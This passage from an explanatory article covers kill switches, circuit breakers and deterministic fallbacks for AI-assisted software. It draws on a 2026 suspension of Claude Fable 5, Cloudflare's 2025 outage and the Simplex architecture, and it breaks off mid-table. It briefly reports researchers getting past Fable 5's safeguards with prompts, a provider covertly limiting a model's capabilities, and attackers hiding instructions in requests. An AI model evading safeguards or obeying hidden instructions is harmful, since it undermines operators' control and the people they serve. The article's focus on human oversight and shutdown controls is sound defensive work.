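# Kill switches and rule-based fallbacks for AI-assisted software

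## What a kill switch for AI components does

A kill switch is a control that lets the operator of a program stop it from using one or more AI models without releasing new code. The service then continues with fixed rules, human staff, or fewer features. An operator might use the switch because a model has begun to give bad answers or because an attacker has found a way to steer it. Many operators also rent their models over the network from a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the provider can withdraw a model. Anthropic did so in June 2026, within hours of an order from the US government.

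### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, issued under its powers over exports. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter directed the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, called the directive the most significant US government intervention to date in an AI company's operations.

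Americans lost access too. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody. The order was a response to a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but disputed the reasoning, because weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities in its own tests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after nearly nineteen days. Anthropic promised customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds that it would restore their access as quickly as possible. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 slightly earlier, after the government gave its approval on 26 June.

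A developer, Willison (2026), timed the cut-off with a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute, and published the log in *13th June 2026*. The calls succeeded until 9:58pm Eastern. At 9:59pm, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived, the script got a 404 ("not found") error with a message advising callers to use an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products lost a feature. GitHub (2026) withdrew the model from every version of Copilot, its coding assistant, and kept the other Claude models running. GitLab, a rival host for software projects, had more trouble. Its incident record, *2026-06-13* (2026), reports that every user who chose Fable 5 in the chat tool on GitLab.com got an error, and that the services behind the tool had sustained error rates. Users could continue by choosing another model from the menu. To stop the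 errors, GitLab's engineers merged and deployed a code change that removed Fable 5 from the product.

The damage stayed small because a person was there to pick another model from the menu. When software calls a model by name in the background, no one is there to do that. GitLab also had to ship a new release to fix the problem, which a kill switch is meant to avoid.

Politicians use "kill switch" to mean a way to slow or stop a model at its source, whereas an operator's switch only stops one firm's software from using the model. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the means to slow or stop them, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House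 Democratic* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from being offered to others. A shop that rents a model falls far below both thresholds. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require companies that sell advanced models to have a switch, but would let them decide when to use it. When Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, Senator Rand Paul objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis, which would be an operator's switch. Neither bill has become law. On 26 November the Lieu–Moran bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu wanted it passed before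 the Congress ends in early January. On 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation. If Congress did pass such a bill, a shutdown order would probably affect operators much as the June order did, with the model no longer answering. Any legal duties on operators are separate from these bills.

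### The refund service and the basic terms

An invented example helps define the terms. A shop's refund service receives 1,000 requests an hour. A model settles 800 of them and staff settle the other 200. The model gets 1% of its cases wrong, or eight an hour, and each mistake costs the shop $25, for a total of $200 an hour. The 20 staff can each handle 12 requests an hour, or 240 in all, which is 40 more than they normally get. If the shop turned the model off and put nothing in its place, 760 requests an hour would go unanswered.

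An *AI-assisted path* is any route through the software whose result depends on a trained model's output, including stored output. In the refund service, the obvious path runs from the customer's message to the model's decision. Suppose a model also scores each customer for fraud risk every night, and the software saves the scores in a table. A plain rule that looks up a score the next morning doesn't call a model, but its result still depends on one. Turning off the live calls would leave that path running.

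A *feature flag* is a setting that a program reads while it runs to choose between code paths. The shop's kill switch could be a flag named "use refund model". Staff would turn it off in a control panel, and new requests would take the other path once the change had reached every running copy of the program. Most flags are used for less critical tasks, such as showing a new page design to 5% of customers, and little harm follows if one of them is slow or broken. A kill switch has to work in an emergency, but many organisations have never tested theirs. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent (a model that carries out actions by itself) in real time. Kiteworks sells data-security products, so the figure should be treated with some caution, and stopping an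 agent is harder than stopping a model that only answers questions.

A *circuit breaker* is a component that automatically stops calls to a dependency when failures pass a threshold, then tests whether to resume. The shop might set one to trip when half of the last 100 calls to the model have failed, wait a minute, and then let a single call through. If that call succeeds, normal traffic resumes. A breaker would have worked well on the evening of 12 June, because every call to Fable 5 returned a plain error.

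Once the calls stop, the requests have to go somewhere else. With *failover*, the software hands the same task to another copy, another model or another provider, so a model is still in use. Anthropic's error message pointed callers towards failover, as did much of the advice that followed. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, one security executive suggested a mix of frontier, older and open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download and run), and another suggested infrastructure that lets a firm swap models when necessary. This is sound advice for a loss like June's, when only two models became unavailable. It helps less when the operator no longer trusts any model with the task, or when several providers have problems in the same week. The second case is plausible. Ghaffary and Eastland reported that in late June OpenAI, at the government's request, was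 limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to partners that the administration had approved. OpenAI's existing models stayed on sale, but the same government was putting pressure on two providers at once.

A *deterministic fallback* is a substitute path that uses no model and gives the same output for the same input and state, where "state" means anything else the program consults, such as the date or the customer's order history. It can still be wrong. Suppose the shop allows refunds up to 30 days after delivery, but an engineer writes a fallback rule that counts 30 days from purchase. A customer whose parcel took ten days to arrive asks for a refund 25 days after delivery. The rule counts this as day 35 and rejects her request, as it will every time she asks and for every other customer in her position. If 2% of the 800 requests the model handles each hour are like hers, the rule gets 16 an hour wrong,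 compared with the model's eight. Because the rule is deterministic, an engineer can reproduce the mistake from a single order, find the line responsible and correct it for everyone.

The last three terms describe what happens to a request when a component it would normally pass through has failed. Suppose the shop's fraud check goes down. A service that *fails open* pays refunds without the check, which exposes the shop to fraud. One that *fails closed* refuses refunds, which turns away honest customers. One that *fails stale* uses the last version known to be good, here last night's fraud scores, which is harmless for an hour but perhaps not for a month. In this example, failing stale still relies on a model, because a model produced the scores. Confusingly, engineers call a circuit breaker "open" when it is blocking calls, as in an electrical circuit, while a system that "fails open" lets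 requests through.

### Why a model needs a different switch from ordinary code

Software teams normally respond to a bad release by rolling back to the previous version, then looking for the bug. They also have alarms that go off when error codes pile up. Both remain useful for a program that calls a model, but each has gaps that a kill switch has to cover.

The alarms go off only when something reports a failure. A withdrawn model returns an error, such as the 404 in Willison's log, but a model that has started to make worse decisions still returns a well-written answer and a success code. If the refund model's error rate rose from 1% to 10%, its mistakes would cost $2,000 an hour instead of $200, and a circuit breaker that counts failed calls would still register 800 successes. Ordinary code can also be wrong without raising an error, but the mistake is usually in a line that somebody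 can read. With a model there may be no such line, so operators need a manual control they can use when they suspect a problem, before anyone can explain it.

Rolling back has a different weakness, which is that it restores only the operator's own software. A program that rents a model contains little more than the model's name and the instructions to send it, while the model and its filters run on the provider's machines. On 13 June, an operator who restored any earlier release that called Fable 5 would have got the same 404 error.

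When the model came back on 1 July, it did not behave quite as it had before. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks the risky ones. In the company's testing, it stopped the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It said blocked requests would go to Opus 4.8 instead, with a notice to the user. A firm whose software sent the same debugging request to "Fable 5" on 11 June and again on 2 July could therefore have had it handled differently, and sometimes answered by a different model, without changing its own code.

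Anthropic announced that change, but providers do not always announce their limits. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had covertly restricted the model's usefulness for AI research and had reversed the policy by 10 June, the day after launch. A customer who ran into the restriction had no obvious way to tell it from a weakness in the model or a fault in the customer's own instructions.

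How much of this applies depends on where the model runs. If an operator downloads an open-weight model and keeps the exact file on its own servers, the provider can't withdraw it remotely. If the operator also saves every version of its instructions and reference data, a rollback should restore something close to the earlier behaviour. The model can still give fluent wrong answers, and a rollback won't help if the earlier version had the same fault.

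## Finding every path that depends on a model

A kill switch stops only the paths that someone has connected to it, so an operator who wants to turn off every model first needs a full list of the paths that depend on one. Most teams can name the model their product advertises, but they are less likely to remember a small classifier that sorts incoming messages or a table of scores that a model filled in last night. No single search finds every path, so teams need several searches that cover one another's gaps.

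### Searching code, logs and bills

Engineers can begin by searching the code for the names of model providers, their programming libraries and their models. They should search configuration files too, because a program often reads the model's name from a setting. Some models run inside the program without a provider, so engineers should also search for machine-learning libraries and trained model files. A code search can find calls that haven't run for months, but it misses scripts kept outside the company's repository and calls that pass through a shared internal tool with a name like "text helper".

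Outbound network logs catch many of those because they record which machines contacted a provider, however the code is written. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, joined seven other agencies in publishing guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams and power stations. They advise operators to keep flow and access logs for AI endpoints (the network addresses where models answer) and to track outgoing data by machine and by identity. The logs miss any model that runs on the same machine as the program, because it sends nothing over the network.

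Engineers can check the list against the provider's bills. The refund service should call its model 800 times an hour. Suppose the provider's usage report shows 1,800 calls an hour. The extra 1,000 calls exactly match the number of refund requests that arrive each hour. An engineer investigates and finds a second, smaller model that a contractor added two years ago. It reads each request and decides whether to send it to the refund model or to staff. Nobody had thought of it as part of the refund service's AI.

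### Asking vendors what their products contain

Logs and bills show little about a model that a software vendor runs on its own servers. The shop's help-desk software might use one to summarise each customer's history, but the shop's network log would show only a connection to the help-desk company, so the shop has to ask the vendor.

In their joint guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to negotiate contracts in which vendors give explicit details of their AI features. Vendors should also supply a software bill of materials (a list of the components in a product) and explain where the models come from and where they run. If a vendor finds signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, it should tell its customers. Operators should ask whether the product can work on their own premises, or without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. The contract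 should specify when AI features can be turned on or off and give the operator control over this. The guidance is non-binding and written for critical infrastructure, and a small shop has less bargaining power than a power company. But the shop can ask its help-desk vendor the same questions, and a refusal to answer is worth recording.

A standard format for the answers is starting to appear. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. These include the name, version and producer of each model in a system, and the outside services that the system exchanges data with. An operator that receives such a list could copy much of it into its own inventory.

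An AI bill of materials may be incomplete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) analysed about 97,500 bills of materials generated for models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The files followed the required format but were only moderately complete, and they often left out a model's intended use and technical limitations, so a file can pass a format check with important fields empty. Because these files were generated automatically for individual models, they provide little direct evidence of what a commercial vendor would disclose.

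### Tracing stored output

For each model on the list, engineers should find where its output goes, then find everything that reads from there. The output often passes through several tables. In the refund service, a rule might use the nightly fraud score to hold risky refunds for review, and the rule's results might feed a weekly report that managers use to set refund limits.

Labels and summaries written by a model are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary data. If staff read a model's summary of a customer's history instead of the history itself, even the 200 requests that staff settle depend on a model. A search tool may store embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, for its documents in advance. But it normally has to put each new query through the same model to compare it with them, so without the model the search fails even though the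 stored embeddings are intact. Saving the model's name, version and date with every stored output helps engineers find the affected rows if they later distrust the model.

Models that moderate, route and monitor need a deliberate search because none of them produces anything a customer would recognise as AI. A moderation model may decide whether a post appears. A monitoring model may flag unusual refunds, and an operator who turned off every model in an emergency would lose that warning when it was most useful. In November 2025, a background scoring model at Cloudflare took down a large part of the company's network.

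### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, where it speeds up traffic and blocks attacks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score each request from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human), and customers can write rules that block requests with low scores. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses to calculate the score. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it across the whole network so that the model can respond to new kinds of bots.

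In an account published on the day of the outage, Cloudflare (2025) explained that its engineers had changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the feature file listed a table's columns without specifying a database, so after the change it also returned duplicates from a second database. Cloudflare's proxy, the program that customer traffic passes through, set aside memory for at most 200 features, well above the roughly 60 in use. The new file held more than 200, which caused an error that the program did not handle.

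Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. Visitors got error pages on the new version, while pages still loaded on the old one but every request received a bot score of zero. According to Cloudflare's *bot score* documentation, zero means no score was computed, while scores from 2 to 29 mean a request is likely automated. On the old version, a simple rule that blocked everything below 30 would therefore have blocked every request. Customers on that version who didn't use the scores in their rules noticed no problem.

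The failure also affected products whose main job was unrelated to scoring bots. Workers KV, a data store, returned errors because requests reached it through the proxy. Access, which handles logins to companies' internal applications, failed for most users who weren't already logged in. Turnstile, which checks whether a visitor is human, did not load. Cloudflare's dashboard uses Turnstile on its login page, so most customers couldn't log in to change their settings. Email Security temporarily lost a source of data on the reputation of internet addresses and became less accurate at detecting spam. An operator who keeps a kill switch behind a login page should check whether that page depends on a model.

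The engineers took a long time to find the cause. Cloudflare's timeline lists the first customer errors at 11:28, although its text gives 11:20 as the start of the failures. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and staff began investigating a minute later. They looked first at Workers KV, where the errors had appeared. The errors came and went because only part of the database had the new permissions, so each five-minute run could produce either a good file or a bad one. This pattern looked like an attack, and the suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, went down by coincidence.

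At 13:05 the team let Workers KV and Access bypass the failing proxy, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 it was working to restore an earlier version of the feature file. It stopped automatically producing new files at 14:24 and had a correct file across the network by 14:30, when most traffic was flowing again. A backlog of login attempts then overwhelmed the dashboard until about 15:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a later repair plan, lists the failure as lasting about two hours and ten minutes, but the timeline has three hours between the first errors and the main fix.

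ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), which measured the outage from outside, found that failures were concentrated among services that used bot management. From about 11:48, some organisations redirected their domain names to their own servers instead of waiting for Cloudflare to recover. This brought their sites back, but without Cloudflare's bot protection and often with slower responses. When X did this, the network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds.

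The model's scores were not the problem. Customers used them as one input to their own rules, and a site could have served pages without them. But the new proxy could not continue without a valid feature file, so in practice serving traffic depended on the scoring model. An inventory that listed only the places where software reads the score would have missed this dependency. The inventory also has to include what each model needs to start, and what the surrounding program does when that is missing. A switch that made the proxy ignore the scores but still load the file would probably not have prevented the crash.

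### Recording what happens when the output fails

Each path needs a short record that names its owner, who can make decisions about the path, and its consumer, which is whatever uses the output. The record also describes how critical the path is and what happens if the output is absent, late or wrong. These failures can be very different. On 18 November, the new proxy failed because it could not produce a score, while the old one kept running with a wrong score. Lateness needs its own entry because a program that waits 30 seconds for each answer can run out of capacity even if every answer eventually arrives.

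Here are three records for the refund service, including the routing model that turned up in the bill.

| Path | Owner | Consumer | If absent | If late | If wrong | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing of new requests | None yet | Refund model and staff queue | All 1,000 requests an hour stop | Every request waits | Hard cases go to the model and easy ones to staff | Critical |
| Refund decision | Refunds team | Payment system | 800 requests an hour have no decision, and staff can take only 40 of them | Customers wait and may ask twice | Each mistake costs $25 | High |
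| Nightly fraud score | Fraud team | Rule that holds risky refunds | New customers have no score | The rule uses older scores | Honest customers wait, or fraudsters get paid | Medium |

The routing model is the most critical of the three, though it is probably the cheapest to run. If it stops, the refund model receives no input and the staff sit idle. The shop should therefore judge how critical a model is by what happens without it, rather than by its price or size. Choosing what the software should use in place of the missing output is a separate decision.

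### Testing the list by blocking every model

Engineers can find what the list has missed by blocking all model traffic in a test environment and seeing what breaks. For the refund service, they would replay a day of past requests twice, once normally and once with the models blocked, and compare the results. They should record changed results as well as errors and delays, because a program can carry on with a meaningless value, as Cloudflare's old proxy did. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so a second normal run helps show how much the results vary without the block. Any difference that the list doesn't explain suggests that a record is missing.

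Uber has run a similar test on ordinary services, at a much larger scale. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company prepared to shut down its less critical services when one of its two regions failed. This was safe only if the critical services could work without them, and many could not. One tool monitored live traffic and flagged any service that consistently returned errors when another service it called had failed. It found 3,041 unsafe dependencies. A second tool analyzed the source code to check whether an error could spread, and found another 1,114, some in code that seldom ran. Engineers also blocked traffic to the less critical services in steps, from 0% to 100%, and certified only the services that kept working under the full block.

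Blocking network traffic does not stop models that run inside a program, so engineers also have to remove those models' files from the test copy. Stored output also hides dependencies. If last night's fraud scores are still in the table, the refund rule will pass the test even though it depends on a model. The engineers should therefore empty those tables and run the test long enough to include nightly and monthly jobs. They should also check that the test environment uses real models. Many test environments use canned answers instead, so blocking the models has no effect and the test cannot show which paths depend on them.

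The test is good at finding missing records, but a clean result does not prove that the list is complete. Bansal and colleagues report that Uber's test environment still differed significantly from its live system, and that live drills exposed local problems that broad testing had missed, such as longer driver response times at certain airports.

### Refusing unregistered models

The register goes out of date as soon as a developer adds another model call, unless the operator blocks calls that aren't in it. In a common arrangement, all model calls go through one internal gateway, which holds the only copies of the providers' access keys. Each call includes the name of its path, and the gateway rejects any name that isn't in the register. A firewall blocks direct calls to the providers. For models that run inside a program, the release system can compare each model file's hash, a kind of digital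 fingerprint, with those in the register and refuse to install unknown files.

Uber tests new releases similarly. Each new version of a critical service goes first to a zone that receives 2% of a region's traffic. The system blocks less critical services there for five minutes and automatically withdraws the new version if it fails without them. Over 45 days, at roughly 8,000 deployments a week, the check caught three regressions. Bansal and colleagues attribute the low number to the source-code tool catching most problems before release. A company with far fewer engineers could begin with the source-code check, which doesn't need a separate zone or live traffic.

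Refusing unregistered calls can also cause an outage. If a developer renames the refund path and forgets to update the register, the gateway will reject 800 good requests an hour. If the gateway can't load the register, it could reject everything, much as Cloudflare's proxy did when it couldn't load its feature file. The operator can reduce the risk by logging unregistered calls, rather than refusing them, for the first few weeks, and by having the gateway keep the last register that worked.

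Mozilla has applied a similar rule to new features in its Firefox browser. Its *AI controls are coming to Firefox* announced a single place to block current and future generative AI features, starting with version 148 on 24 February 2026. At launch the controls covered five features, including translation and a sidebar chatbot. By late November, the administrator policy in Mozilla's *AIControls* listed eight, along with a default setting that administrators can lock. A user who turned on the master setting in February does not have to block each new feature, because Firefox blocks it by default. Users can still make exceptions for individual features. When Firefox blocks a feature that runs on the user's device, it also deletes any model already downloaded.

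The "Block AI enhancements" setting covers less than its label might suggest. According to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, it leaves out traditional machine learning that classifies, ranks or personalises, which would include Cloudflare's bot model and the shop's routing model. Extensions can also continue to use outside AI services, and the setting has no effect on the websites a user visits. eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps* (2026) found no documented way for administrators to enforce the policy on Android or iOS. An operator who builds a master switch should write down which kinds of model it covers, so that on-call staff don't assume everything is off.

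## Choosing what the software does without the model

For each path on the list, the operator has to decide what the software will do while the model is off. It's best to decide early, because an on-call engineer woken at 2am would have trouble designing a replacement. The essay *The Kill Switch Nobody Wired Because the Feature Never Failed* advises teams to define the switch's possible positions in advance, so the engineer only has to pick one.

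### The options

The AWS design guidance page *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* recommends that a component keep doing its main job when something it relies on fails, even if it has to serve slightly old data, different data or none. For example, if a shop's home page can't load its recommendations, it should still show the customer's orders. AWS treats the choice of what to give up as partly a business decision. It advises teams to avoid fallbacks in general, and to make any they do use much simpler than the main path.

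Six options cover most paths:

| Option | What it preserves | What it loses | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last good result | Speed and familiar output | Anything that has changed since | The facts change quickly, or the operator distrusts the model that produced the result |
| Fixed rules | Immediate, consistent answers | Cases that depend on free text or judgement | A rule is wrong, or people learn to exploit it |
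| Templates or keyword search | A basic version of a writing or search feature | Tailored replies, and results that use different words from the query | Users mistake a general reply for advice on their own case |
| Human queue | Judgement in difficult cases | Speed | Requests arrive faster than staff can handle them, or waiting does harm |
| Hiding the feature | The rest of the product | The feature itself | Other software needs the feature's output |
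| Refusing the request | Protection against wrong approvals | Service to honest customers | Refusal does serious harm, as when a patient can't order medicine |

Software can reuse the model's last good result when many people can share one answer, such as a summary of a product's reviews. This does not work for a new refund request, which has no earlier result to reuse. Using stored results can also violate an order to turn off all AI, because a model wrote them. Whoever gives the order should say whether it covers stored output.

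Many AI features began as additions to something simpler. *The Disable Switch Is the Real Product*, an essay on designing fallbacks, lists a search box, a template, a rules engine and a human queue as examples. The older version may still be in the code, but somebody has to maintain it. Keyword search needs an up-to-date index of words, which a team may have deleted when it moved to embeddings. A human queue needs staff who still remember how to settle ordinary cases.

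The same essay recommends a separate switch for each capability. If a document editor's image generator starts producing copyrighted material, the operator can hide the generator's button and leave grammar correction and translation running. The essay also recommends a message explaining what is off and how to continue by hand, so users know whether to wait.

### Why a second model is not enough

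Failover to a second model can't satisfy an order to turn all AI off, whether the order comes from a regulator or from a manager who no longer trusts automated decisions. The second model may also have the same weakness as the first. For example, both may follow instructions that an attacker hides in a refund request. A team under pressure may still prefer failover, because a second model can do nearly everything the first one did.

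The names on a control panel can obscure whether a setting still needs a model. *The Kill Switch Nobody Wired* suggests five positions: live, degrade, abstain, static and off. "Degrade" sends the work to a smaller model, and "abstain" keeps the feature running but makes it decline more often. Only "static", which shows prewritten or unprocessed text, and "off" work without a model.

Visa has replaced fixed rules with a model in one of its own fallbacks. When a bank's systems are down, Visa answers payment requests on the bank's behalf, which the industry calls stand-in processing. Traditionally, it followed fixed rules that the bank had chosen and that ignored each account's history. According to Visa's *Smarter STIP*, the rules approved 67% of payments, compared with 93% when the banks answered for themselves. During an eight-hour outage at a large Canadian processor in February 2019, stand-in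 processing declined all 600,000 transactions.

In October 2020 Visa launched a deep-learning model that imitates each bank's decisions, and it reports a match of over 95%. These are Visa's own figures for a service it offers to banks, but they suggest that cautious rules turn away many good customers. They also show why operators are tempted to put a model in the fallback. If Visa had to turn off all AI, including this model, it would have to return to fixed rules, so a firm in its position should keep the old rules working.

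### Failing open, closed or stale

An operator can choose between failing open, closed or stale by comparing the harm caused by a wrong approval, a wrong refusal and a delay. Suppose a fraction *p* of requests deserve refusal, a wrong approval causes harm *A* and a wrong refusal causes harm *R*. Failing open causes an average harm of *p* × *A* per request, and failing closed causes (1 − *p*) × *R*. Failing open causes less harm when *p* is below *R* / (*A* + *R*).

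Holding a request until the check returns does only as much harm as the delay causes. The harm from failing stale, which means using old data, depends on how quickly that data goes out of date. Engineers can estimate this harm by applying last week's data to today's cases and counting the mistakes.

The following figures are invented, but they show how the answer varies:

| | Spam filter | Refund | Fraud check on a $100 order |
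|---|---|---|---|
| Share that deserves refusal | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Cost of a wrong approval | $0.05 | $25 | $100 |
| Cost of a wrong refusal | $5 | $25 | $20 |
| Average cost of failing open | $0.025 | $2.50 | $1 |
| Average cost of failing closed | $2.50 | $22.50 | $19.80 |
| Average cost of a delay | $0.01 an hour | $0.50 an hour | $5, because some customers cancel |

For the spam filter, holding a message is the best option for the first two and a half hours, and after that delivering it unchecked is better. Real mail systems use both approaches. Postfix, a widely used mail server, can pass messages through an outside filter. According to Postfix's *MILTER README*, if the filter fails, the server by default returns a temporary error so that the sender tries again later. An administrator can instead configure the server to accept the message, reject it permanently or quarantine it.

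Gmail delivered messages unchecked when its spam checks had high failure rates on 24 January 2026. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) gives the duration as 4 hours and 53 minutes. A banner warned users that Gmail hadn't scanned the message for spam, unverified senders or harmful software. Engadget's *Google says it's fixed the Gmail issue that led to flooded inboxes* (2026) also reported delayed messages, which caused problems for people who needed login codes. Such cases don't show up in an average cost of one cent an hour. During such an outage, a filter could fail stale, blocking senders on yesterday's list to reduce the spam.

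If a fallback lets unchecked text through with a warning, the software receiving it has to act on the warning. Microsoft runs a content filter alongside the models it rents out through its Azure cloud. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with a success code and an error message in a separate field. A program that checks only the success code would treat the text as filtered. A homework site for children should look for the error and withhold the text. When the possible harm is irreversible or illegal, the operator may have to fail closed, blocking whatever can't be checked, even if letting it through would be better on average.

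For refunds, making customers wait up to five hours costs the shop less than approving every request. Failing closed, which means denying every request, is much worse than either because most customers who ask for a refund deserve one. The shop can't fail stale by reusing an earlier decision, because a new request doesn't have one.

The fraud check should fail open for a $100 order, at least on these figures. *Transaction risk prevention*, from the payment company Stripe, gives an example in which the fraud evaluation hits an error, Stripe reports the risk as unknown, and the payment still goes through. Some firms prefer to refuse the payment. Paymentology's *Stand-in Processing* describes two services for card issuers whose own systems don't respond. The basic service declines every payment, and the enhanced one can also approve payments by preset criteria.

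The shop could decide by order size. Suppose holding an order costs $5, a wrong approval costs the order's full value, and 1% of orders are fraudulent. Approving an order unchecked then costs more on average than holding it once the order exceeds $500. But fraudsters may notice that the check is off, and if they raise the fraudulent share to 10%, the shop should start holding orders at $50. Last night's fraud scores would help with returning customers, if the shop may still use the model's stored output.

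### The Simplex architecture

Engineers who build aircraft and robots have a more formal way to pair a complex component with a simple one, called the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarised it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

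*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduced the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but prevent it from adding, changing or deleting items. A short piece of verified code then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always correct even when the fast program fails.

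The Simplex design has three parts: a complex controller that normally runs the system, a simple verified controller, and decision logic that switches between them. A computer that steers a vehicle often can't check whether a command is correct, so Simplex checks whether the command would keep the vehicle in a state from which the simple controller could recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines an admissible state as one that satisfies every safety limit, and a recoverable state as an admissible state from which the simple controller can guarantee that all future states are recoverable too.

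*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between admissible and recoverable states with a car driving towards a wall. A car travelling at speed *v*, with brakes that slow it at a constant rate *a*, needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. If the wall is at distance *d*, the state is recoverable only when *v* is at most √(2*ad*). With brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second and a wall 50 metres away, the limit is about 28 metres per second, or 102 km/h. At 120 km/h, the car's state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't recoverable because the car can no longer stop in time.

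The decision logic must therefore switch before the limit. If it checks ten times a second, a car at 28 metres per second travels 2.8 metres between checks, so the switch needs at least that much margin. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example of pairing the two kinds of controller. Its normal flight software is complex, while its secondary controller uses simpler control laws from the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

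The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot passed out over Arizona and his aircraft went into a dive. Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Some of this carries over to business software. The refund shop doesn't need to understand its model to check that a refund is no larger than the original payment. Sha also lists three properties that engineers must verify, and each has an equivalent in the shop:

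- Faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part. The rules should run as a separate program that doesn't need anything from the model.
- The simple part runs on time. The rules need enough computing capacity for all 1,000 requests an hour.
- The simple part works despite the faults it is meant to survive. The shop should test the rules with every model unavailable.

The switch also has to work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system fault crashes the safety controller or the decision logic, the safety guarantee no longer holds. The shop would have the same problem if its model, rules and kill switch all relied on one database and that database failed.

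The guarantee mostly doesn't carry over to the shop. It relies on a mathematical description of how the system moves, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the guarantee is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from that description. The shop has no equation for how customers behave. It could prove that its rules follow the written refund policy, but not that the policy is right for every customer. A wrong refund also happens in a single step, with no gradual approach for the decision logic to detect. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) draws a similar contrast in its proposal for checking changes that AI agents make to cloud systems. Runtime shields usually guard controllers that act continuously, whereas a change to a cloud system is a single event, and any assurance about its meaning remains probabilistic.

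Researchers haven't settled how widely the approach applies. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls its adaptation to language-model agents an open question, because their failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored instructions rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors. The approach is also supposed to let engineers replace the complex component without repeating the safety argument. A draft paper, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), argues that nobody had stated the precise conditions under which this holds, and that one widely used way of certifying such systems violates them.

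The simple backup controller can itself use AI. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup, which allows the backup to be a neural network. Such a system could be safe but still fail to comply with an order to turn off all AI.

The shop can borrow the practice of switching while recovery is still possible. That roughly means switching while staff can still clear the queue in time and the shop can still afford the total of wrong refunds. It can also borrow what Hobbs and colleagues call latched switching, in which the backup stays in control until the system meets a stated release condition. An unlatched system returns to the main controller as soon as the state is safe again. A manual kill switch should latch, because an hour without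 problems on fixed rules doesn't show that the model is ready to be turned back on.

### Writing the refund rules

When every model is off, the refund service also loses the small model that routes requests, so all 1,000 requests an hour go to the rules. The rules can use order records and the boxes the customer ticked on the form, but they can't interpret the customer's message. The program tries the rules in order and stops at the first match.

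| Rule | Condition | Decision | Reason | Model score | Requests an hour |
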